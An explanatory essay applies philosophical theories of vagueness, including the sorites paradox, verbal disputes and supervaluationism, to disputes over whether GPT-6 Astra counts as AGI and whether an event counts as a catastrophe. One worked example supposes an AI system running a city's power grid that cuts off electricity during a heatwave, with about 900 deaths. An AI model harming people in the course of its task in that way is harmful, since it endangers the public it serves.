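# Theories of vagueness and how to settle claims that AGI has arrived or that an outcome was catastrophic

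## Why it is hard to say whether AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ, and even under a single definition, some systems may neither clearly meet it nor clearly fail to meet it. Philosophers call words with unclear cases like these vague, and they have argued since antiquity over how statements containing such words can be true or false. "Catastrophe", which also matters in debates about AI, is vague too. Theories of vagueness are therefore relevant when someone has to decide whether an unclear case counts as AGI or as a catastrophe.

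### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate computer software much as a person does. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He had once predicted that AGI would come in one big moment, but he told reporters that it had come in bits and pieces and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack (quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered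 that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once did in an agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI had claimed that AGI had arrived. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI presents Astra as the likely onset of AGI. Horne (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI is not officially calling it that. Judging by what OpenAI published, Horne seems to be right. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. The announcement on its forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, contains it only in a benchmark's name and in a line about the company's mission.

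Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, was less guarded. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". In the same short post, which Kanchwala reproduced in full in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, he gave the number of chips, congratulated OpenAI and said that 400,000 more chips were coming, but he did not define AGI. He had already declared AGI in March, when he pointed to the success of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Duprey (2026) recounted in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* that Huang told investors on an earnings call on 26 August that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI". This is an odd claim, because the G stands for "general". On the same call, Huang called such milestones "kind of senseless".

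Others denied the claim for various reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that nobody has a definition or measure stable enough to judge by. Both spoke to the Australian magazine Information Age for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The article also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissing AGI on a podcast as an "irrelevant marketing term". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, thought the model impressive but suspected that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He wrote this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a post he marked as very tentative.

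None of the claimants named a test that a system must pass to count as AGI. Brockman came closest when he boasted of Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players must work out. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had said when it launched the games that mastering them would not prove AGI. After testing Astra, it called the result a major milestone but added, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The deniers had no agreed test either, and Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single one.

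OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but this definition leaves most of the difficulty unresolved. It is unclear how autonomous a system must be to count as "highly autonomous". Johnson pointed out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also asked which humans, which tasks and which tools OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" refers to.

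### Vague words, borderline cases and tolerance

A vague word has borderline cases and no apparent sharp boundary. A borderline case is one to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows the relevant facts. The standard example is "heap." One grain of wheat is not a heap, but a million grains piled up are a heap. Somewhere in between are piles that a competent speaker of English is unsure whether to call heaps, even after learning how many grains there are and how they are arranged.

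The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall. He is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more precisely would not settle the question. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave an early account of such cases in 1902. He held that the uncertainty arises because speakers' habits with the word never settled the matter, not because anyone is ignorant. Many philosophers still accept something like this, but some do attribute the uncertainty to ignorance, because they think speakers' habits fix a boundary that nobody can find.

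Vague words also seem to have a property that the philosopher Crispin Wright named tolerance, meaning that a very small difference never changes whether the word applies. For example, removing one grain from a heap still leaves a heap. Tolerance causes most of the trouble with vague words, even though it looks harmless and almost part of knowing what a word means.

"AGI" fits the pattern. A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, and a system that did every intellectual task at least as well as the best human expert clearly would be. A system between these might do a good deal of office work unaided but still need people to fix mistakes no clerk would make. It is hard to believe that solving one more task on a long list could make such a system AGI. "Catastrophe" fits the pattern too. A workplace accident that bruises one person is not a catastrophe, and a pandemic that kills a billion people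 is one, but it is unclear whether ten thousand deaths spread over a decade and several countries would count. A single additional death never seems to turn a lesser disaster into a catastrophe.

Unclear cases also arise when things are unfamiliar. It is unclear whether someone who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him, because nobody ever needed a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speakers leave their criteria undeveloped where they see no need for a decision, so one should expect borderline cases among unfamiliar things. AI systems are unfamiliar in this way. Until recently, anyone who could help prove a new theorem about prime numbers could also do whatever an ordinary eight-year-old can do, so people never had to settle which of these abilities "general intelligence" requires. Astra helped prove such a theorem but, if Walsh is right, cannot do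 everything an ordinary eight-year-old can.

Brockman offers to let users decide whether AGI has arrived, but it is not obvious that they are free to. A speaker can clear up an ambiguous word by saying which meaning he had in mind, but he cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Listeners would think he was giving the word a special meaning for some purpose, perhaps a good one. Wright and Diana Raffman allow speakers more freedom. They hold that nobody is ever obliged to call a case borderline, and Raffman has some evidence from colour words, where a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. But even on their view, a user who decides that Astra is AGI has not discovered anything that obliges another user to agree.

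### The argument on a series of 101 systems

To see what tolerance leads to, imagine a row of 101 AI systems, numbered 0 to 100, each slightly more capable than the last. Systems 0 to 40 are clearly not AGI, systems 41 to 70 are borderline, and systems 71 to 100 are clearly AGI. Even after exhaustive testing, informed people do not know whether to call the borderline systems AGI.

The row is a simplification in two ways. Real systems cannot be ranked on a single scale of capability, because one may be better than another at mathematics but worse at booking a flight. The borderline region also would not start sharply at 41, just as nobody can name the second when day turns to twilight. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning vagueness in where the borderline cases begin and end. The row still meets the conditions for a puzzle of this kind: its systems are ordered on a scale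 that determines whether the word applies, neighbours differ only slightly, and there is a clear case at each end.

The puzzle is the sorites argument, after *soros*, the Greek for heap. Writers usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). On the row of systems, it goes like this as a chain of conditionals:

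- System 0 is not AGI.
- If system 0 is not AGI, then system 1 is not AGI.
- If system 1 is not AGI, then system 2 is not AGI.
- (and so on, one premise for each pair of neighbours)
- If system 99 is not AGI, then system 100 is not AGI.
- Therefore, system 100 is not AGI.

Nobody disputes the opening premise that the first system in the row is not AGI. Tolerance supports each of the hundred conditionals, since a slight gain in capability should not turn a system that is not AGI into one that is. The argument uses only one rule of logic, which allows us to infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". Applying this rule a hundred times leads to the conclusion that system 100 is not AGI, even though it clearly is.

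The argument also works downwards. System 100 is AGI, so system 99, which is barely weaker, is AGI too, and so on down to system 0, which may be no better than a pocket calculator. Together, the two arguments imply that no system in the row is AGI and that every system is. When a real model is released, a sceptic may say that it is only a little better than its predecessor, which everyone agreed was not AGI, while an enthusiast may say that it falls only a little short of something everyone would call AGI. Both remarks can be accurate, but neither settles whether the model is AGI, because the same kind of remark can be made at every point in the row.

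A natural reaction is to throw out tolerance. There are good grounds for it, too. The logician George Boolos noticed that anyone who accepts the general principle behind the conditionals has also accepted its absurd consequences, such as "if system 0 is not AGI, then system 100 is not AGI", so the principle looks bad even before one walks through the steps. But rejecting it has a price, which the line-drawing form of the argument brings out:

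- System 0 is not AGI.
- Not every system in the row fails to be AGI (system 100 is AGI).
- Therefore, some system is AGI while the one before it is not.

A(n) means "system n is AGI" and ¬ means "not". From ¬A(0) and A(100) it follows that, for some n from 0 to 99, ¬A(n) and A(n+1). Some systems in the row are AGI, so one of them has the smallest number, k. Since system 0 is not AGI, k is not 0, so there is a system k − 1. That system is not AGI, because k is the smallest number of any system that is. Given where the clear cases lie, k must be one of the 31 numbers from 41 to 71.

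This conclusion sounds almost as bad as the earlier one, because it puts a precise boundary in the row. AGI would begin at, say, system 58, and system 57 would narrowly miss it. In ordinary logic, "some neighbours differ in whether they are AGI" and "no neighbours differ" contradict each other, so anyone who denies one must accept the other.

An informal version, called the forced march, resembles the way the question comes up in the press. Someone leads a competent speaker along the row and asks at each system, "Is this one AGI?" She says no at systems 0, 1 and 2. She must stop saying no somewhere before 71, and wherever she stops, she has treated two systems differently even though she can see no difference that matters between them. Whether anyone can put a date on AGI when progress is this gradual is a separate problem.

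### Four theories in brief

Much of the case for a sharp line comes from bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. If each of the 101 statements of the form "system n is AGI" is either true or false, then there is a first true one, counting up from 0, and it marks the boundary. Theories of vagueness differ largely in how they deal with this argument.

Epistemicists hold that every statement is either true or false, so they accept that some system is the first AGI, though nobody can know which one. Supervaluationists hold that "AGI" could be made exact in many acceptable ways, and that a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. On this view, "system 90 is AGI" is true and "system 55 is AGI" is neither true nor false. "Some system is the first AGI" is still true, because every acceptable way of making the word exact draws a line somewhere.

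According to degree theories, a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, so "system 55 is AGI" might be true to degree 0.5. Each conditional in the chain is then slightly less than fully true, and a hundred small shortfalls add up to a large one. Contextualists think the line moves with the speaker's standards and interests. Some add that it never lies between the two systems the speaker is currently comparing, which would explain why every step looks safe.

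### What a vague word is still good for

An older response avoids the choice by holding that logic does not apply to vague words. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, took this view and regarded vagueness as a defect of ordinary language. Altman makes a somewhat similar but less exact complaint when he dismisses "AGI" as too poorly defined to argue about. The problem is that the same reasoning would rule out many other words. "Tall", "old", "bald", "blue" and "child" are all vague, and so, arguably, is "precise". People use these words successfully every day without concluding that a single grain makes a heap. Most theorists take that success as a sign that the sorites argument contains a mistake and that the words themselves are not defective.

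Such words save effort because they cover broad categories. A shopper can ask for a red sweater without knowing scarlet from crimson. But a broad category can still have exact boundaries, as "prime number" does, so the vagueness itself may have no use. Borderline cases may only be a side effect of the way people talk.

Either way, borderline cases are a smaller problem than the sorites argument makes them seem. In the invented row, 71 of the 101 systems are clear cases, and everyone who understands the term "AGI" classifies them the same way. Two engineers who disagree about system 55 can still agree that system 20 is not AGI and that system 90 is. If they had bet on whether AGI would exist by a certain date, and the best system on that date was number 20 or number 90, they could settle the bet without a theory of vagueness.

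## First step: missing facts, different definitions or a borderline case

Two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI may not be looking at a borderline case at all. One of them may not have seen the test results, or they may mean different things by "AGI". Theories of vagueness do not help with either problem, so it is worth ruling both out before choosing a theory. Three questions, asked in this order, usually do it:

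1. Would more measurement settle the dispute? If so, facts are missing.
2. If nobody may use the word "AGI", does any disagreement remain? If not, the dispute is about the word.
3. If everyone accepts one definition and the same facts, is it still unclear whether the system meets it? If so, the case is borderline.

Real disputes often mix these problems, so the questions are more useful for pulling a dispute apart than for labelling it.

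### Missing facts

If two people disagree about whether there is a heap of grain behind a locked door, they should open the door. Measuring a man won't settle whether he is tall if everyone already knows he is 1.8 metres. To find out which kind of dispute they have, people can say before a test which result would change their minds. Someone who claims that AGI has arrived might agree to give up the claim if the system fails at a month of ordinary clerical work, and a sceptic might agree to accept it if the system succeeds. They should then run the trial. If neither can name such a result, more testing probably won't resolve their disagreement.

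"Missing facts" here means facts that somebody could find out. Epistemicists think borderline cases also involve ignorance, but of a kind no test can remove.

### Banning the word

William James, the American philosopher, described campers arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks round a tree while the squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. James answered that the man does go round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Distinguishing these two meanings settles the argument.

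Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, builds a test on cases like this. He counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. Because people often can't say what they mean by a word, he bars the word and asks them to find another sentence that they still disagree about. The new sentence has to be part of the original dispute, which roughly means that settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree about the original sentence too. If they find such a sentence, they were arguing about more than a word, and if they can't, the dispute was almost certainly verbal.

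For example, people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can stop using the word and still disagree about whether he held the knife. If people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they usually have nothing left to disagree about.

When each side has a definition to offer, Chalmers replaces the disputed word with two numbered ones. AGI₁ could be a system that outperforms people at most paid work, and AGI₂ a system that learns new skills as efficiently as people do. Two people arguing about a model may discover that they both consider it AGI₂ but not AGI₁, and disagree only about which definition deserves the name "AGI". Or they may disagree about whether AGI₂ will soon lead to AGI₁, which is a real disagreement about technology and the labour market that they can discuss without using the disputed word.

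The test can miss a real disagreement when a language has no other words for stating it. If "good" were a language's only moral word, for example, banning it would leave people unable to state any moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks this seldom happens in English, and it is unlikely to happen with "AGI", since people define the term in other words. But they should also ban close synonyms such as "human-level intelligence", or they will continue the same dispute using those.

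A verbal dispute can still be worth having when someone gains or loses by what a word covers. Chalmers mentions laws, contracts and prizes. OpenAI and Microsoft had good reason to care about the word "AGI" when their agreement gave it a contractual effect. People can also be too quick to dismiss a debate as verbal. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually choose their words carefully. The burden seems lighter for debates conducted in short posts on X.

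The test also does not distinguish a difference in definitions from a borderline case. Chalmers imagines two speakers who agree on someone's height and disagree only about whether he is tall. He counts their dispute as verbal, even if epistemicists are right that "tall" has a hidden boundary and both speakers mean the same thing by it. By the same reasoning, two engineers who agree about everything system 55 can do, and disagree only about whether to call it AGI, have a verbal dispute. They may still share a definition, but they have to state their definitions to find out.

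### The main definitions and their vague words

OpenAI's 2018 Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" and to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it does not explain these terms further. "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages, and it could mean just over half or nearly all. "Outperform" could mean doing the work better, faster or more cheaply, and the comparison could be with an average worker or a very good one. What counts as "economically valuable" also shifts as prices change. If AI made translation almost free, translation would account for less of the economy's value, so a system's success at translation could move it further from meeting the definition. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different phrase, "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work.

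A definition based on a sum of money would be more exact. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes one in its overview of AGI definitions, based on generating $100 billion in profits. But an advertising system that was good at nothing else could meet that definition, and few people would call it generally intelligent.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) rates systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. An "Emerging" system is "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". "Competent" means "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults", "Expert" means at least the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" at least the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system is also classed as either narrow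 or general, and a general one covers a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

The generality axis is still vague, even though the percentiles look exact. A Competent AGI has to reach its percentile on "most cognitive tasks", and the authors hesitate to say what share that is. They expect it to be very high, though probably below 100%, which is a stricter reading of "most" than many people would give it. They also leave open which tasks count. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two grades of generality and propose five.

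Morris and colleagues could also have chosen a comparison group other than "skilled adults". They compare a system's English writing, for example, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Three years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, divided cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compared systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The choice of group makes a large difference for programming, because most adults in such a sample cannot program, whereas the median skilled programmer can.

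A third family of definitions concerns learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much it practised and how hard it is to generalise to the new tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent.

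ARC Prize has worded this idea in several ways. *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". ARC Prize's report on Astra describes it as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", which is more demanding because of "any". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) refers to "efficiently acquiring new skills and solving novel problems" and does not mention humans in that sentence. "Efficiently", "match" and "novel" are all vague. ARC Prize rejects the economic definition because a developer with enough training data can improve a system's skill at particular tasks without making it any better at learning.

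Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, thinks one-sentence definitions of this kind are bound to fail. He argues that a claim about AGI is undefined until the speaker states the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Within his formal framework, he proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. This matters for anyone writing a test, but a definition that specified all of these things would be a new technical term, and people could still ask whether it captures what they meant by "AGI".

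### Ambiguity and vagueness

"Bank" is ambiguous because it has one meaning to do with money and another to do with rivers. "Tall" is vague because its single meaning has an unclear edge. A word can be both. "Child" can mean a son or daughter of any age, or a young person. If someone calls a forty-year-old a child, it helps to ask which meaning she has in mind. That question doesn't help when she calls a sixteen-year-old a child and means a young person, because that meaning has an unclear edge.

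A rough test for ambiguity is whether using a word in two senses at once sounds like a pun. "She keeps her money in one bank and her boat by the other" sounds like a joke because "bank" has two meanings in it. "Both brothers are tall" never sounds like a joke, even if one brother is a borderline case. If one laboratory built a system that does most paid work better than people, and another built one that learns as efficiently as people, "Both laboratories have built AGI" might mislead, but it would hardly be a pun. Ordinary usage therefore doesn't make clear whether "AGI" is ambiguous between the two.

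In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine suggested that vagueness is like ambiguity on a large and systematic scale, as if "tall" had a separate exact meaning for each height at which someone could reasonably draw the line. Philosophers call these exact meanings precisifications. But Fine noted that people learn the meanings of an ambiguous word one at a time, whereas they grasp the precisifications of a vague word all together, by learning its one vague meaning. He compared ambiguity to several pictures laid on top of one another, and vagueness to a single unfinished picture with notes on how to complete it.

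### One concept or several

The verdict on a particular system can depend on whether rival definitions of AGI are precisifications of one concept (ways of making it precise) or express different concepts. A system might outperform people at most paid work but need far more practice than they do to learn an unfamiliar game, so that it meets some definitions and fails others. If the definitions are precisifications of one concept, the system is a borderline case of AGI. If they express different concepts, it is clearly AGI in one sense and clearly not in another, and the right response to "Is it AGI?" is to ask which sense is meant.

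Precisifications have to agree about the clear cases, and the rival definitions of AGI seem to, at least about a pocket calculator and a system that matches the best experts at everything. Precisifications also have to respect links between cases: if a man counts as tall, anyone taller does too. The definitions of AGI can disagree about these links, because one that tests paid work and one that tests learning may rank two systems in opposite orders. Two cut-offs for "tall" never reverse the order of two people. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, concludes that the leading definitions measure different quantities and are not rival estimates of the same one.

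That seems right about what the definitions measure, but it does not prove that "AGI" has several meanings. "Healthy" also covers several scales, such as stamina and blood pressure, and people weigh them differently, but nobody concludes that the word is ambiguous. Whether the definitions of "AGI" express different meanings or are precisifications of one meaning probably depends on the speaker. Someone who has the Charter in mind means what the Charter's definition says, and different readings of its "most", such as 80% or 95% of work, are precisifications of that. Someone who means only "about as capable as people" has nothing more definite in mind, and for her the Charter's definition and Chollet's may both be precisifications of that looser meaning.

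### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

Some writers doubt that people will ever agree on a definition. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested". Competent speakers argue endlessly about how to apply them, because calling something art or a democracy is partly praise. More evidence does not end the argument if people value different things.

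"Intelligence" is partly like this. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that "intelligence" and "AGI" both describe and evaluate, so every definition involves a judgement about what is worth having. The Charter puts paid work ahead of unpaid work, and Morris and colleagues put mental abilities ahead of bodily ones by not requiring physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, add that using the same word creates an illusion of consensus. They compare AGI with privacy, which other scholars have called essentially contested, and want researchers to treat disagreement about AGI as a sign of conflicting values.

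Aguilera Briones makes the more limited claim that AGI partly fits Gallie's description. Gallie also required the rival parties to recognise a shared example of the concept, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. The human mind might be such an example, since ARC Prize calls it the only existence proof of general intelligence. To show how much depends on the definition, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others, including the one based on skill acquisition, did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose and scored the definitions, so someone else might score some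 of them differently.

Evidence can still change some of these verdicts. Aguilera Briones cites a best competition score of 24% in 2025 on ARC Prize's private puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry on the same series, ARC-AGI-2, scored 91.25% in December 2026. ARC Prize responded by planning a harder test of the ability to invent new ideas. Someone who thinks AGI is essentially contested may see this as proof that the argument will never end, but ARC Prize can fairly answer that it never considered success on its puzzles sufficient for AGI.

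Chalmers's method suggests a better reply: people who disagree about whether paid work or quick learning matters more can argue about that directly, without arguing over which one deserves the name "AGI". People making a bet can also adopt a definition without thinking it the best one. Adopting a definition this way works less well for a law, because the choice may favour one company over another and give the disadvantaged company reason to object. Aguilera Briones therefore puts less weight on finding the true definition than on asking who has the authority to adopt and revise one.

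### Two disputes worked through

Suppose one engineer says that GPT-6 Astra is AGI and a colleague denies it. One missing fact is how well Astra does on GDPval, a test of economically valuable tasks. The news site EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for Astra. That result would be relevant if the engineers are arguing about whether Astra can do paid work, although success at separate tasks would not show that it could hold down a job.

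They then stop using "AGI". The engineer says Astra learns unfamiliar games in no more moves than people need. Her colleague says it couldn't do an accountant's work unsupervised for a month. If each accepts what the other says, they disagreed only about what "AGI" means. If she thinks it could do the accountant's work, they disagree about what Astra can do, and a month's trial at that work would help settle it.

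Finally, they adopt ARC Prize's definition, under which AGI can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in a standard set-up that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, explains how the company got a similar jump from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The engineers know both of Astra's scores and are missing no facts, but they still have to decide what counts as "the system". Burnell and colleagues favour testing a system together with its built-in tools, though they admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games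 in the standard set-up.

"As efficiently" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to moves or money. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. But its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. The engineers can resolve both ambiguities by saying what they mean.

Suppose the engineers choose the richer set-up and count moves, and later tests show that Astra learns 95% of human skills as efficiently as people do. Astra isn't AGI if "any skill" is read strictly. But no single person can acquire every human skill either, so the engineers may want to allow some exceptions, and the definition doesn't specify how many. They now agree on the facts and the definition but still don't know whether Astra is AGI, so Astra is a borderline case.

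The same questions work for a harmful event. Imagine an AI system running a city's power grid cuts off electricity during a heatwave, and two officials disagree about whether the result was a catastrophe. Early reports mention 40 deaths. Heat deaths are easy to miss, so the officials wait for statisticians to compare the month's deaths with the usual number, and the estimate rises to 900.

The officials still disagree, so they stop using the word "catastrophe". They find that one of them meant an event that kills a great many people, while the other meant an event from which a city never recovers. Both accept that about 900 people died and that the city was back to normal within a fortnight, so this part of their dispute was verbal. They find that they also disagree about whether the night staff could have restored the power by hand, which is a factual question that an inquiry can investigate.

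The officials may still have reason to argue about the word. Chalmers notes that calling an act "torture" or "terrorism" can change how a community treats it, even when nobody disputes what happened. "Catastrophe" could have a similar effect if legislators were more willing to act after an event described that way. Suppose the officials agree to use the word for events that kill a great many people. They know roughly how many died and what they mean by "catastrophe", but neither can say whether 900 deaths are enough.

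## Supervaluationism: checking a claim against every acceptable definition

The officials who cannot say whether 900 deaths are enough for a catastrophe could pick a minimum number, but several numbers would fit the word equally well. Supervaluationists think the officials can settle many claims without picking one, because a claim is true if it is true on every number that fits.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed the technique in the 1960s for sentences about things that do not exist, such as Pegasus. Kit Fine applied it to vague words in 1975, and Rosanna Keefe defended it in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000).

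### Which exact meanings count

A precisification is an exact meaning of a vague word that sorts every case into a yes or a no. "An event that kills at least 1,000 people" is a precisification of "catastrophe". Many precisifications are useless. Defining "AGI" as any machine that runs on electricity would be exact, but a pocket calculator would then count as AGI. Supervaluationists therefore consider only admissible precisifications, which must classify the clear cases correctly and preserve the relations between cases.

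Fine called these links penumbral connections because they hold even in the penumbra, the region of borderline cases. For example, if *n* grains of sand make a heap, so do *n* + 1, as Halpern (2018) notes in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*. Similarly, if one system is AGI, any system at least as good in every respect is AGI too. A definition that counts system 50 as AGI but not system 60 would be inadmissible, even though both systems are borderline and either verdict would be acceptable on its own. The link does not apply when each of two systems is better than the other at something.

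A statement is supertrue if it is true on every admissible precisification, and superfalse if it is false on every one. Supervaluationists equate truth with supertruth and falsity with superfalsity. A statement that is true on some admissible precisifications and false on others is therefore neither true nor false, which is called a truth-value gap. The gap does not require anyone to be ignorant of anything. Fine attributes it to incomplete meaning, and David Lewis attributed it to speakers' indecision among the exact meanings available to them.

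### The 31 cutoffs

The invented row of 101 systems has a single scale, so an admissible precisification of "AGI" is a choice of the first system that counts as AGI. The clear cases leave 31 possible choices, systems 41 to 71. System 56 is AGI on the 16 cutoffs from 41 to 56 and not AGI on the other 15.

| Statement | Cutoffs on which it is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| System 20 is AGI | 0 of 31 | False |
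| System 41 is AGI | 1 of 31 | Neither |
| System 56 is AGI | 16 of 31 | Neither |
| System 70 is AGI | 30 of 31 | Neither |
| System 90 is AGI | 31 of 31 | True |
| If system 50 is AGI, so is system 60 | 31 of 31 | True |
| Some system is the first AGI | 31 of 31 | True |
| System 56 is the first AGI | 1 of 31 | Neither |

Systems 41 and 70 get the same verdict, although one is AGI on only one cutoff and the other on all but one. Supervaluationists use the counts only to check for unanimity, not as probabilities or degrees of truth.

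### How the sorites argument fails

The sorites argument had a hundred conditionals of the form "if system *n* is not AGI, then system *n* + 1 is not AGI". Each is false only on the cutoff that makes system *n* + 1 the first AGI. For 69 of them that cutoff is inadmissible, so they are true. The other 31, from the step between systems 40 and 41 to the step between 70 and 71, are each true on 30 admissible cutoffs and false on one, so they are neither true nor false. The argument is logically valid, but not all its premises are true.

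No single conditional is false on every cutoff, which may be why none of them looks like the mistake. But the general claim that no step makes the difference is false on every cutoff, because every cutoff falls at some step.

Supervaluationists have to accept the line-drawing form of the argument, which concludes that some system is AGI while the one before it is not. That looks like the sharp boundary they wanted to avoid. They reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a sharp boundary would require a particular system of which it is true that it is the first AGI. There is no such system, even though it is true that some system is the first. Similarly, a bookshop that has taken an order owes the customer a copy of the book, but there is no particular copy on its shelves that it owes her.

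### Either-or statements with neither half true

The reply implies that an "either-or" statement can be true when neither half is true. Suppose two engineers bet on whether system 56 is AGI. "Either she has won or he has" is true, because on each cutoff one of them wins. But "she has won" is not true, and neither is "he has won". This is uncomfortable because most people expect a true "either-or" statement to have at least one true half, and whoever holds the stakes needs to know which half is true to pay the winner.

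Fine defends the either-or statement by arguing that vagueness belongs to language and not to the things described. However speakers completed the meaning of "AGI", system 56 would either count as AGI or not, so the statement would be true. Keefe admits that this result is counterintuitive but accepts it because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals. Nicholas Smith, who combines precisifications with degrees of truth, treats "true on every acceptable interpretation" as a rule for when to call something true, and denies that it describes a further kind of truth.

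Someone who finds none of this convincing can refuse to call the either-or statement true. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) describes how to do this with Strong Kleene logic. This logic leaves the same simple statements neither true nor false, but works out each compound statement from its parts. If both halves of an either-or statement are neither true nor false, the whole statement is too.

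But Strong Kleene logic also loses the links between cases. "System 50 is AGI and system 60 is not" should be false, since system 60 is better, and it is false on every cutoff. In Strong Kleene logic it is neither true nor false, because the same holds for both of its parts. A judge needs to be able to call that combination a mistake. For her purposes, accepting an odd either-or statement seems better than losing the links.

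### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared the model against tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed. It used those tests because Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman had named none. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the Society conceded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Supervaluationists do not need one, because if Astra were AGI on every acceptable definition, they could call it AGI without choosing among the definitions.

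The society's list includes Alan Turing's Imitation Game, psychometric tests, a test of ordinary employment, measures of how long an AI can work alone, and records of robots and self-driving cars. It also includes ten tasks from a bet that Gary Marcus made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The table below compares four of the society's tests with the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

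| Test or definition | What a system has to do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Converse as a person would | Only evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Originate something its designers cannot account for through its design | Only evidence from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules of unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
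| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Complete at least eight of ten | No known success when Astra came out |
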